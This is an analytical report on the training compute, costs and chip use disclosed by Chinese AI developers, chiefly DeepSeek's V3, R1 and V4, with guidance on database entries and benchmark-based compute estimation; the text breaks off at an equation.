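The withdrawal does limited harm to AI databases, because the Top500 ranks machines by a test designed for scientific computing, and AI companies in either country have little reason to enter. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* accepts that Chinese owners may have become more secretive, but argues that this has not affected its coverage. Still, Top500 entries were one of its most important sources, so its researchers now have fewer ways to learn about new Chinese systems.

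American export rules may also discourage AI developers from disclosing their chips. They cut China off from Nvidia's best chips in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800, with slower connections between chips, to comply with the rules, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until the United States banned it a year later. Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek all named the H800 in their 2024 and 2025 reports. They may have had more H800s than anything else. But a company that had trained on banned chips would be unlikely to say so in a technical report, so the hardware developers disclose is likely to be what they could buy lawfully.

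There is some reason to think other hardware is in use. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, says other Chinese laboratories rely on smuggled chips and on Nvidia chips rented abroad, but gives no figures for either. Renting abroad can be legal, but a company that publicized it might prompt the United States to forbid it, and the company renting out the chips might also prefer to keep the arrangement private.

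Z.ai has an especially clear reason to be cautious about disclosing compute. The Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List in January 2025, saying its research supported China's military modernisation. Z.ai's report on GLM-4.5, published later that year, gives the parameter and token counts but not the chips used in pretraining.

### Why they publish anything

Chinese developers also gain a good deal from publishing, including reputation. According to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), Chinese models made up 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the preceding year, more than any other country's. A technical report helps other developers decide whether to build on a model.

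Recruitment is another reason for openness. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet Waves in 2024 that China should contribute to technical progress instead of freeriding on it. He described open source as more a cultural practice than a commercial one, and said it wins a company respect and makes it attractive to engineers. But ChinaTalk, citing Chinese reporters, writes that DeepSeek has since lost core researchers to Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi.

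Developers who cannot buy the best chips also like to show how much they achieve without them. In *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua argues that chip restrictions pushed Chinese companies away from the American approach of building closed systems with enormous computing power. Ma says they concentrated instead on efficiency and low running costs, and used open releases to attract developers who would build on their models.

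Both men explain why a company would release its model, but neither gives it a reason to publish a full account of its hardware. A company that wants to look efficient has good reason to announce the cost of a cheap run, as MiniMax did for its last stage of training, and can leave out runs that were expensive or failed. ChinaTalk reports, from Chinese journalists' sources, that DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025. Published GPU-hours and costs for Chinese models are therefore likely to come from the more efficient runs, and anyone who treats them as typical will underestimate what Chinese companies spend.

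### The move towards closed releases in 2026

When DeepSeek released V4 for download in April 2026, ChinaTalk described it as an exception to a recent trend of Chinese laboratories moving away from open releases. ChinaTalk attributes the trend to financial pressure, because anyone can run an open model without paying its developer, and Chinese developers have far less investment than American ones. It estimates that investors from the Gulf states have put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Going public has increased the pressure on MiniMax and Z.ai to earn revenue, but their prospectuses contain spending figures that technical reports lack.

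The trend did not last, or at least did not affect every developer. Moonshot released Kimi K3 for download in July. Zhang reports that on 3 August MiniMax released the weights of its video model H3, and Alibaba, which had kept Qwen3-Max closed, announced Qwen3.8-Max and promised its weights for the following week. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) observed in mid-August that open releases had continued despite repeated predictions that Beijing would stop them.

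Qwen3.8-Max illustrates how a closed release can remove information from the record. Alibaba says the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. Each trillion tokens of training therefore takes 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP (6 × 95 × 10⁹ × 10¹²), and the run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP at about 17.5 trillion tokens, roughly half the number Alibaba used for Qwen3.

If Alibaba had kept the model closed and announced only its total parameter count, researchers would have had to guess how many parameters were active. Alibaba did roughly this in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max-Preview, which Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, names among the first Chinese models with more than a trillion parameters. In the five models in the table with known sizes, 3 to 10 per cent of parameters are active. At those shares, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters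 would have about 70 to 240 billion active ones, so the compute estimate would be uncertain by a factor of more than three even if Alibaba had published the exact number of tokens. If it had published neither the active parameter count nor the token count, researchers would have only test scores and guesses about the company's hardware.

### What Chinese rules require

No known Chinese rule requires developers to publish their training compute. The 2023 rules on generative AI services require a provider to explain to regulators, when they inspect it, the sources, scale and type of its training data and how its algorithm works. The rules do not mention compute, but a regulator that knows the scale of the data can probably obtain better compute figures for a model like Doubao than any foreign database has.

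Webster concludes that Beijing is still working out how open it wants the AI industry to be. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for China to encourage open source but also stressed security and control. Earlier that month, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limits on overseas access in meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai.

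In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and computing clusters. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with state television said the controls would cover transferring a model or running it on foreign servers, but not letting foreigners use it over the internet. The account also announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for open releases, so the government evidently does not intend to end them. But if the rules take effect in this form, companies will find it simpler to sell access to a closed model abroad than to publish its weights, which gives them another reason to choose the kind of release that usually comes with the least disclosure.

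## Were DeepSeek's GPU-hour and cost figures for V3 accurate?

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023, released its V3 model for download in December 2024 and published a detailed account of the training. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Investors around the world then sold technology shares, according to CTV News in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Most of the headlines cited V3's training cost of $5.576 million, and critics soon accused DeepSeek of hiding chips or spending.

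DeepSeek's GPU-hour figure for V3 is probably accurate for the training run it covers. DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying those hours by an assumed hourly rental price per GPU and said so, but many readers mistook the result for the total cost of developing V3.

### What DeepSeek reported

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 671 billion parameters for V3, 37 billion of them active, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and the report divides the GPU-hours into three stages.

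| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Context extension trained V3 further on longer texts so that it could handle 128,000 tokens at once. Post-training then turned the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. DeepSeek adds that these costs cover only the "official training" of V3 and exclude earlier research and experiments. This caveat comes directly after the total, so anyone who read the original paragraph would have seen it.

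DeepSeek also says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take exactly 2,664,000 GPU-hours, which is the pretraining total DeepSeek reported. The company therefore seems to have calculated the total from the cluster's normal speed instead of adding up logged hours. If so, the total leaves out any time the cluster stood idle after a hardware failure. The omission is probably small, because DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, which would have wasted more time.

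### Do the hours fit the model?

The usual formula, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for pretraining. Spread over the reported 2.664 million GPU-hours (9.59 billion GPU-seconds), that is an average of about 343 trillion FLOP per second per GPU.

An H800's peak speed is about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. V3's utilisation was therefore about 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak or 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak, both well within the chips' limits. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the work and more precise ones for the rest, so the appropriate figure lies between the two.

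*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that the cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the original figure. The paper puts utilisation at 39 per cent of the 16-bit peak instead of 35 because it counts 250 billion operations per token, while the formula gives 222 billion. The formula leaves out part of the work of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Using the higher count, pretraining took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two papers agree well, but both come from DeepSeek.

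V3's figures can be compared with those for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from the same year. Meta reported that training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. This implies 342 trillion FLOP/s per chip, practically the same as V3. The H100 and DeepSeek's H800 have the same peak speed, so DeepSeek may have gained speed by using 8-bit numbers and lost it again through the H800's slower connections.

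V3 needed 11.6 times fewer pretraining GPU-hours than Llama because it needed 11.6 times fewer operations. The two developers used similar amounts of text, but Llama has 405 billion active parameters and V3 only 37 billion. DeepSeek's figures therefore imply an ordinary training speed per chip. The Swiss model Apertus-70B trained a little slower, at about 290 trillion FLOP/s per chip, based on the 15 trillion tokens and 6 million GPU-hours listed in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026).

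Epoch AI's early 2025 newsletter article *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calls underreporting implausible and the reported GPU-hours "if anything high" for a model of V3's design. It puts utilisation at 23 per cent of the 8-bit peak, assuming the slower of two versions of the H800. DeepSeek's engineers later specified the faster version, which lowers the figure to 17 per cent.

The article's explanation for the low speed is still good. V3 splits most of its parameters into 256 "experts" per layer, spread over many chips, and each token goes to eight of those experts. Over the run, the chips had to send about 10²⁰ bytes just to deliver tokens to their experts on the forward pass through the model. If all of this had gone over the slower network between servers, it would have taken 11 days. Returning the results and correcting the parameters would have made that several times longer,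 perhaps longer than the 55 days the run lasted. DeepSeek avoided the delay by computing and communicating at the same time, and by keeping much of the traffic on the faster links inside each server.

Some of the scepticism came from V3's test scores, which seemed too high for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta had used about twice as much compute on Llama 3 70B, a clearly weaker model. Epoch AI attributes the difference to design improvements that Llama lacked, and possibly to better data. DeepSeek published the design, so other developers could test it. It also trained V3 on outputs from one of its own reasoning models, which can raise scores while adding very little to the recorded cost.

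*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reaches a similar total using V3's parameter counts and a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives 13.4 trillion tokens, 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. The close match is partly luck, so it is weaker support than it looks. The rule comes from dense models, but the calculation applies it to all 671 billion parameters, active or not. Many developers also train on far more text than the rule recommends.

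### What the arithmetic can't rule out

A company could easily invent a token count and calculate matching GPU-hours, and the checks above would not detect it. If DeepSeek had actually trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens at the same speed, pretraining would have taken 5.3 million GPU-hours. Halving both figures would have produced the table DeepSeek published.

Outsiders have to rely on DeepSeek's own report of the number of tokens, as they do with other developers' models. The number of chips is equally hard to check, because 4,096 chips running for 27 days would use the same GPU-hours as 2,048 running for 54. DeepSeek could also have trained a full-sized model, abandoned it and started again. It would presumably have counted the abandoned run as prior research, which the published total excludes.

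The type of chip is easier to check. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers that depend partly on the chip generating them, and faint traces of these numbers survive in the finished weights. Unemployment Labs, in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), looked for the hardware and settings that would reproduce these traces. V3's traces match Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

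But the test cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100 or an H200. It also identifies only the chips on which DeepSeek started the model, though the same chips probably trained it. Unemployment Labs also estimates that the run needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the reported 2,048. That estimate relies on DeepSeek's token count, so it is another check on whether DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other.

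DeepSeek had a motive to understate its GPU hours and costs, because a company short of chips wants to look efficient. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes this point in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects.

A large understatement of V3's compute would still be hard to believe. If the true compute were ten times higher at the same model size, DeepSeek would have had to train on 148 trillion tokens, four times as many as Alibaba reported for Qwen3. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken about 45 trillion tokens and 8.1 million GPU-hours, or five and a half months on the reported cluster. DeepSeek could have understated its figures by a third, or even a half, without anyone noticing, but V3 would still be well below the threshold.

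### What does the $5.576 million cover?

DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This was fair, since MiniMax's figures for its M1 model work out to about $2.07. The V3 run would cost $4.2 million at $1.50 an hour and $8.4 million at $3.

DeepSeek probably never paid this rent, because it describes the cluster as its own. Lambert puts the market price of an H100 at $30,000. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, before servers, networking or electricity. Charging all $61 million to V3 would overstate the model's cost, because a company that buys chips uses them for many projects. A notional rent is a reasonable way to estimate V3's share, but it isn't what DeepSeek spent.

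The programmer Simon Willison wrote that developers could now train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. That is defensible for a developer that already knows exactly what to do and has the data ready, but the figure leaves out what DeepSeek spent to reach that point.

Lambert estimates that the experiments behind V3's pretraining used two to four times as much compute as the reported run. Developers usually test ideas in thousands of small runs so that they rarely waste a big one. Lambert's own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a method for its Tülu 3 model, and only one of them would appear in an account like DeepSeek's. If the estimate is right, V3 took a total of 8 to 14 million GPU-hours, which would cost $17 million to $28 million at $2 an hour. That is still little for a leading model, and it excludes the cost of staff and of the reasoning model that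 supplied some of V3's data.

Lambert also estimates DeepSeek's total yearly costs at closer to $500 million, but admits to knowing little about business costs in China. This estimate covers a year of running the whole company, which had 139 technical authors on the V3 report alone, so it does not contradict the cost of one training run. Lambert originally wrote that "the cited numbers are not yet true", then added a correction explaining that the criticism was aimed at the public reaction, since DeepSeek had stated what its figure left out.

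### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

The highest widely quoted estimate comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. These included around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell in China at the time. They put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

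The article offers little evidence for these figures. Patel and colleagues introduce the chip numbers with "we believe" and refer readers to a model that SemiAnalysis sells. They give some background that makes a large stock plausible. High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s, an earlier Nvidia chip, in 2021, before any export restrictions, and DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of GPUs. Patel and colleagues are more confident of a much lower figure, that DeepSeek and High-Flyer have invested more than $500 million in GPUs. SemiAnalysis follows the chip trade closely, so its estimate deserves some weight, but a database should not record it as a measurement.

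The 50,000 figure is also easy to misquote. Patel and colleagues warn that 50,000 Hopper chips are not 50,000 H100s. If 30,000 of them were H20s, each with about 15 per cent of an H100's 16-bit speed, the total would be roughly 25,000 H100-equivalents. Lambert, citing earlier estimates, gives a range of 20,000 to 50,000 "A100 equivalent" chips. An A100 has about a third of an H100's speed, so 50,000 could mean three quite different amounts of computing, depending on whether it counts H100s, a mix of Hopper chips or A100-equivalents.

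DeepSeek could have had access to a stock of this size and still trained V3 on 2,048 chips. High-Flyer and DeepSeek share the chips, keep them in several places, and use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. Ten thousand H800s running all year would provide 87.6 million GPU-hours, more than 30 times what DeepSeek reported for V3. Zhao and colleagues say they designed a network that could connect up to 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over 2,000, so DeepSeek could have owned many other chips without being able to add them to this cluster.

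Patel and colleagues accept that $6 million is the GPU cost of the pretraining run, but they call the headline figure "wrong" and compare it to quoting one line of a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. Their firm, which has the highest estimate of DeepSeek's hardware, does not dispute the V3 calculation, only how others interpreted it.

### R1 and the American allegations

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it did not say how much compute the extra training had taken. Patel and colleagues thought this was deliberate, because disclosing the figure would show that the company had more GPUs than it wanted to admit. DeepSeek published the figure that September, in material accompanying the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in Nature.

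The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company first used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned to reason by trial and error. It then used the same chips for about 80 hours to train R1 itself, and another 5,000 GPU-hours to create training data. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The arithmetic is correct, except that DeepSeek equates 80 hours with "about 4 days" when it is closer to three.

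Several headlines presented $294,000 as the cost of training R1, which invited the same mistake as with V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that this sum is on top of about $6 million for the base model. The two published totals add up to $5.87 million and exclude the preliminary experiments, for which DeepSeek used A100s and a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model. Peer reviewers may have asked for clearer figures, but they would not normally inspect a company's computer logs.

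The disclosure also shows that outside estimates can be far off. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that R1's extra training cost about $1 million and that its R1-Zero stage used 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The cost estimate was more than three times DeepSeek's later figure, and the FLOP estimate was probably too high by a much larger factor. Each chip would have had to run at about 85 per cent of its 8-bit peak to perform that many operations in 101,000 GPU-hours, which is not credible for this kind of training.

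Epoch AI had assumed 1,024 questions with 64 answers each at every step, and had warned that this was its least certain input. In a smaller experiment with similar methods, DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 answers each. If it did the same for R1-Zero, Epoch AI's formula gives only about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the original estimate. The chips would then have averaged around 1 per cent of their 16-bit peak. This is low but possible, because in reinforcement learning chips spend much of their time generating answers one token at a time. For this stage of training, GPU-hours are much more informative than a FLOP estimate.

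American officials also suspected DeepSeek of holding H100s without authorisation. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that, in response, Nvidia confirmed it had delivered the H800s before the restrictions on them took effect, and DeepSeek acknowledged in its paper that it had used A100s in preparation.

These replies don't settle the matter. Nvidia vouched for the H800s, but the officials were asking about H100s. DeepSeek could have trained V3 and R1 on lawfully bought H800s and also owned smuggled H100s. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in showing that its sales to China were legal. American officials, however, have not published evidence that would let anyone test the claim, and the traces in V3's weights would look the same whichever chip was used.

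Whether DeepSeek used H100s or H800s makes almost no difference to V3's training compute, because the two chips have the same peak speed and the number of operations depends only on the model and its data. However, 10,000 unrecorded H100s would matter a good deal to an estimate of China's chip stock.

### How much research compute goes into final runs?

DeepSeek has not published its total spending on compute. Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed what they spent on compute for research and development in the documents for their January 2026 listings on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in such documents, so these figures are probably more reliable than a cost given in a technical report.

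*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared this spending with the cost of the models each company released. Neither company had disclosed a full year of 2025 spending, so Denain and Wu used the latest four quarters available. They matched these to models released one quarter later, since developers spend the money some months before a release. They took each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database and converted it into dollars, assuming rent of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour and utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining.

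| Company | Spending period | Compute for research and development | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

The companies used the rest for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models they never released. Epoch AI estimated every figure in OpenAI's row, whereas the Chinese companies disclosed their totals and only their shares are estimates.

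The exact shares are uncertain. Denain and Wu had to guess the compute cost of MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, with a 90 per cent interval from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, though this is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's total covers computing that it bought from other firms, but not its own machines, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 per cent. The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run, so their share of FLOP would be smaller than their share of spending.

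None of these problems is likely to push the final runs' share of spending above half. V3's utilisation of 35 per cent is at the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed. If MiniMax and Z.ai matched that utilisation, their final runs cost less than estimated and made up an even smaller share of spending.

For MiniMax, outsiders can compare an advertised cost with the company's actual spending. MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for a year of research and development, more than 260 times the $534,700 it announced for the last stage of training M1. The M1 figure was clearly labelled, but readers could learn almost nothing from it about MiniMax's research spending.

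If V3's final run took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as these companies' final runs did, that compute would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in total. This is only an illustration, because DeepSeek released several models and its research programme went beyond V3. But Lambert's separate estimate of $17 million to $28 million overlaps with the lower end, so a total of a few tens of millions of dollars seems more likely than $6 million or $1.6 billion.

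Some observers expected Chinese companies to need fewer experiments because they can learn from American companies. MiniMax's higher share of compute for final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and Denain and Wu rightly draw no conclusion from three companies. A database that records only final runs may miss most of the research compute in both countries, and nobody yet knows whether it misses a larger share in one than in the other.

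### What should a database store for V3?

A database entry that gives only "$5.6 million" or "3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP" would omit the details that caused the confusion. The entry should also give the inputs, where they came from and what they leave out.

| Field | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 37 billion active of 671 billion | Anyone can check the download |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | DeepSeek's statement only |
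| Pretraining compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ by DeepSeek's own count | Calculated from parameters and tokens |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek's statement; the weights match the Hopper generation |
| GPU-hours | 2.664 million, 119,000 and 5,000, by stage | DeepSeek's statement; fits the compute |
| Cost | $5.576 million for the final run | GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | Unknown | DeepSeek expressly excluded them |

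Epoch AI's "confident" label would fit the compute figure. That label's range extends up to three times the estimate, and even that upper limit is just under 10²⁵ FLOP.

The entry should also record the number format. An analyst who knew only the chip and the GPU-hours might multiply the 8-bit peak by a typical utilisation of 40 per cent and get 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the right answer. The same method gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ with the 16-bit peak.

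R1 needs its own entry, linked to V3's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly all of which is V3's pretraining. Adding the two models' compute to get a total for DeepSeek, or for China, would therefore count V3's pretraining twice. Denain and Wu avoided this by counting each base model once.

The field for experiments should stay marked as unknown until DeepSeek publishes a figure, as MiniMax and Z.ai had to when they listed on the stock market. Outside estimates such as Lambert's could go in a note beside the field, with the estimator's name and the date. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 chips should go in a separate record for the company because it covers the chips DeepSeek could use, not those it used for V3.

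## How is compute estimated when a Chinese developer publishes less?

In April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of V4, the successor to V3, and disclosed less about its training than it had for V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, describes two models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens. The report does not give the GPU-hours, cost, chip type or number of chips used to train either model.

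Outsiders can still count V4's operations. For closed models such as ByteDance's Doubao-pro and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, they have to estimate compute from test scores and indirect clues, because the developers published neither parameter nor token counts. This raises the likely error from a few per cent to a factor of ten or more.

### V4-Pro and the 10²⁵ threshold

The usual formula gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for V4-Pro's pretraining, and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for V4-Flash. This puts V4-Pro 3 per cent below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the two published numbers are rounded, the result could be anywhere from 9.5 to 9.9 × 10²⁴. Rounding alone therefore cannot put V4-Pro above the threshold, but other omissions can.

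The largest is probably the part of attention that the formula leaves out, as with V3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents training on Nvidia's B300 chips, puts this part at about 2 per cent of pretraining operations. At that share, the estimate for V4-Pro would rise to 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The share can be much higher in small models, which perform few other operations per token. *ForgeTrain* (2026) reports 19 per cent for a model with half a billion parameters and 27 per cent for one with 130 million.

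DeepSeek published enough about V4-Pro's design for a separate estimate. The model has 61 layers, each with 128 attention heads that compare lists of 512 numbers. To reduce computation, V4 merges earlier tokens into compressed entries. About half the layers put four tokens in each entry and the others put 128, and every layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. Relating a token to one earlier entry, compressed or not, takes 4 × 128 × 512, or about 262,000, operations per layer, and three times as many with the backward pass included.

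Training began with sequences of about 4,000 tokens. At that length, the average token attends to about 24,000 entries across all the layers. This adds 1.9 × 10¹⁰ operations to the 2.94 × 10¹¹ per token that the formula gives, which raises the total by 6 per cent to 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Many documents are shorter than that, and DeepSeek prevents tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. Even so, the total passes 10²⁵ if the average token can attend to about 500 earlier tokens. Later stages used sequences of up to a million tokens, which raises the count further. However, about 0.9 billion of the active parameters probably belong to the table that converts tokens into numbers, and a table lookup takes almost no arithmetic. Excluding them, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* does, lowers the formula's result to 9.5 × 10²⁴.

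A full count of pretraining would therefore probably come out slightly above 10²⁵, though nobody outside DeepSeek can be sure.

Post-training could determine whether V4-Pro exceeds the Act's threshold, since the Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained V4 to imitate them. It did not disclose the compute for either step. About 3 × 10²³ FLOP, equivalent to training V4-Pro on one trillion more tokens, would be enough to raise the formula's estimate above the threshold. Whether the specialists' compute counts towards the total depends on how a regulator treats models trained only as teachers.

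The compute estimate also depends on the version of V4-Pro. SemiAnalysis's InferenceX dashboard lists the final version as released on 13 August 2026, and the April report cannot include any training that DeepSeek added afterwards.

For most purposes, 9.7 × 10²⁴ is still a good estimate. It is well within the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for a "confident" entry, and corrections of this size barely change a chart of national trends. They matter only when counting models above 10²⁵, where a change from 9.9 to 10.1 × 10²⁴ adds a model to the count.

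### What did DeepSeek train V4 on?

If V4-Pro trained at V3's speed, about 343 trillion FLOP/s per H800, its pretraining took about 7.9 million H800-hours. That is nearly three times as many as V3's and would cost about $16 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek has disclosed none of these numbers for V4-Pro. The estimates depend on the assumptions that V4-Pro used H800s and ran as efficiently as V3, both of which are open to doubt.

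The dispute over the chips began before the release. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a claim from unnamed sources that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. The chips had reportedly passed inspection in data centres abroad before being dismantled and shipped to China. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a senior Trump administration official also said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells. The official expected the company to remove technical signs that might reveal its use of American chips.

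When V4 came out, Huawei confirmed that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, according to a Reuters report cited in the Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. GDN Online reports less specifically that Huawei's chips contributed to some of V4's training. Neither article specifies whether Huawei meant pretraining or post-training, and Quartz (2026) notes that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips is unknown.

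The technology site Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely by training on Huawei's Ascend chips. It supports this by noting that Huawei's systems could run V4 from the first day, but that is evidence about running the finished model, not training it. Huawei itself seems to have claimed only part of the training. ChinaTalk concludes instead that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips, although the article elsewhere says only "probably". It also describes DeepSeek as stuck with older Hopper chips, which does not fit the American official's account.

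DeepSeek's report describes V4's training software as built on V3's, which ran on Nvidia chips. It also mentions testing one method for coordinating experts on both Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips, but the speed gains it reports are for running models rather than training them, and DeepSeek released only the Nvidia version of the code. It seems most likely that Nvidia chips did most of the pretraining and Huawei's did some of the work on V4-Flash. The evidence that DeepSeek used Nvidia's Blackwell chips in particular is weaker, because it comes from an official and anonymous sources. Traces in the downloaded weights, like those that identified V3's chip generation, might help test that claim.

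### Which hardware claims affect the compute estimate?

As with V3, the operation count of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP does not depend on which type of chip DeepSeek used. It would change if the token count were different or if training included an undisclosed stage. The type of chip affects how many chips DeepSeek needed and for how long, as the table shows for several possible speeds.

| Chip and assumed speed | Chip-hours for V4-Pro's pretraining | Chips for a 100-day run |
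|---|---|---|
| H800, at V3's speed | 7.9 million | 3,300 |
| B300 (a Blackwell chip), at 18 per cent utilisation | 6.7 million | 2,800 |
| Ascend 910C, at 34 per cent utilisation | 9.8 million | 4,100 |
| Ascend 910C, at 12 per cent utilisation | 28.9 million | 12,000 |

The B300 row uses the peak speed and the average utilisation from the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Even a published utilisation figure can depend on the period measured. Beam's developers measured 21 per cent during steady training but 18 per cent when they included the slow periods after restarts. The Ascend rows assume a peak speed of 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

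The two Ascend utilisation figures come from *SLAI T-Rex* (July 2026), a paper from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. Its researchers trained the released V4-Pro further on Ascend 910C chips. With publicly available software they achieved 11.67 per cent utilisation. Better scheduling, memory management and low-level code raised this to 34.22 per cent. Communication between chips had taken up about half of the measured processing time, and DeepSeek's new form of attention was slow because the arithmetic units were mostly idle while the chips moved data.

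Press reports credited Huawei with the work, but the paper's title page names only the institute. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* says the group included Huawei and used at least 1,000 chips, and traces the claim to the Shenzhen city government.

The project described in the paper started with a finished V4 model and specialised it for operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and logistics. The paper therefore doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips, and the project adds nothing to DeepSeek's own training compute. It does show that Huawei's Ascend chips can train a model of this size at about the same utilisation as V3's H800s, at least in post-training.

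Utilisation matters far more when a developer withholds its token count. If an analyst knew only that a company had used 10 million Ascend chip-hours, the compute estimate would be 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the higher utilisation and 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the lower one. The type of chip would matter just as much, because the analyst would have to multiply by the chip's peak speed.

### Estimating compute from test scores

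For Doubao-pro and GLM-4-Plus, analysts have neither a token count nor a reliable number of chip-hours. One option is benchmark imputation, which works backwards from a model's test results:

1. Collect reference models with known training compute and scores on the same test, taken under the same conditions.
2. Plot score against the logarithm of compute and fit an S-shaped curve. Scores start near the level of guessing, rise as compute increases, and flatten out near the maximum.
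3. Find the point on the curve where the score equals that of the undocumented model, and read off the compute.
4. Repeat with other tests and combine the answers, giving less weight to tests whose reference models are widely scattered around the curve.
5. Use that scatter to put a range around the result, and check the range against anything known about the developer's hardware or spending.

A common equation for the curve is

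S = g + (100 − g) / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ C − m)))

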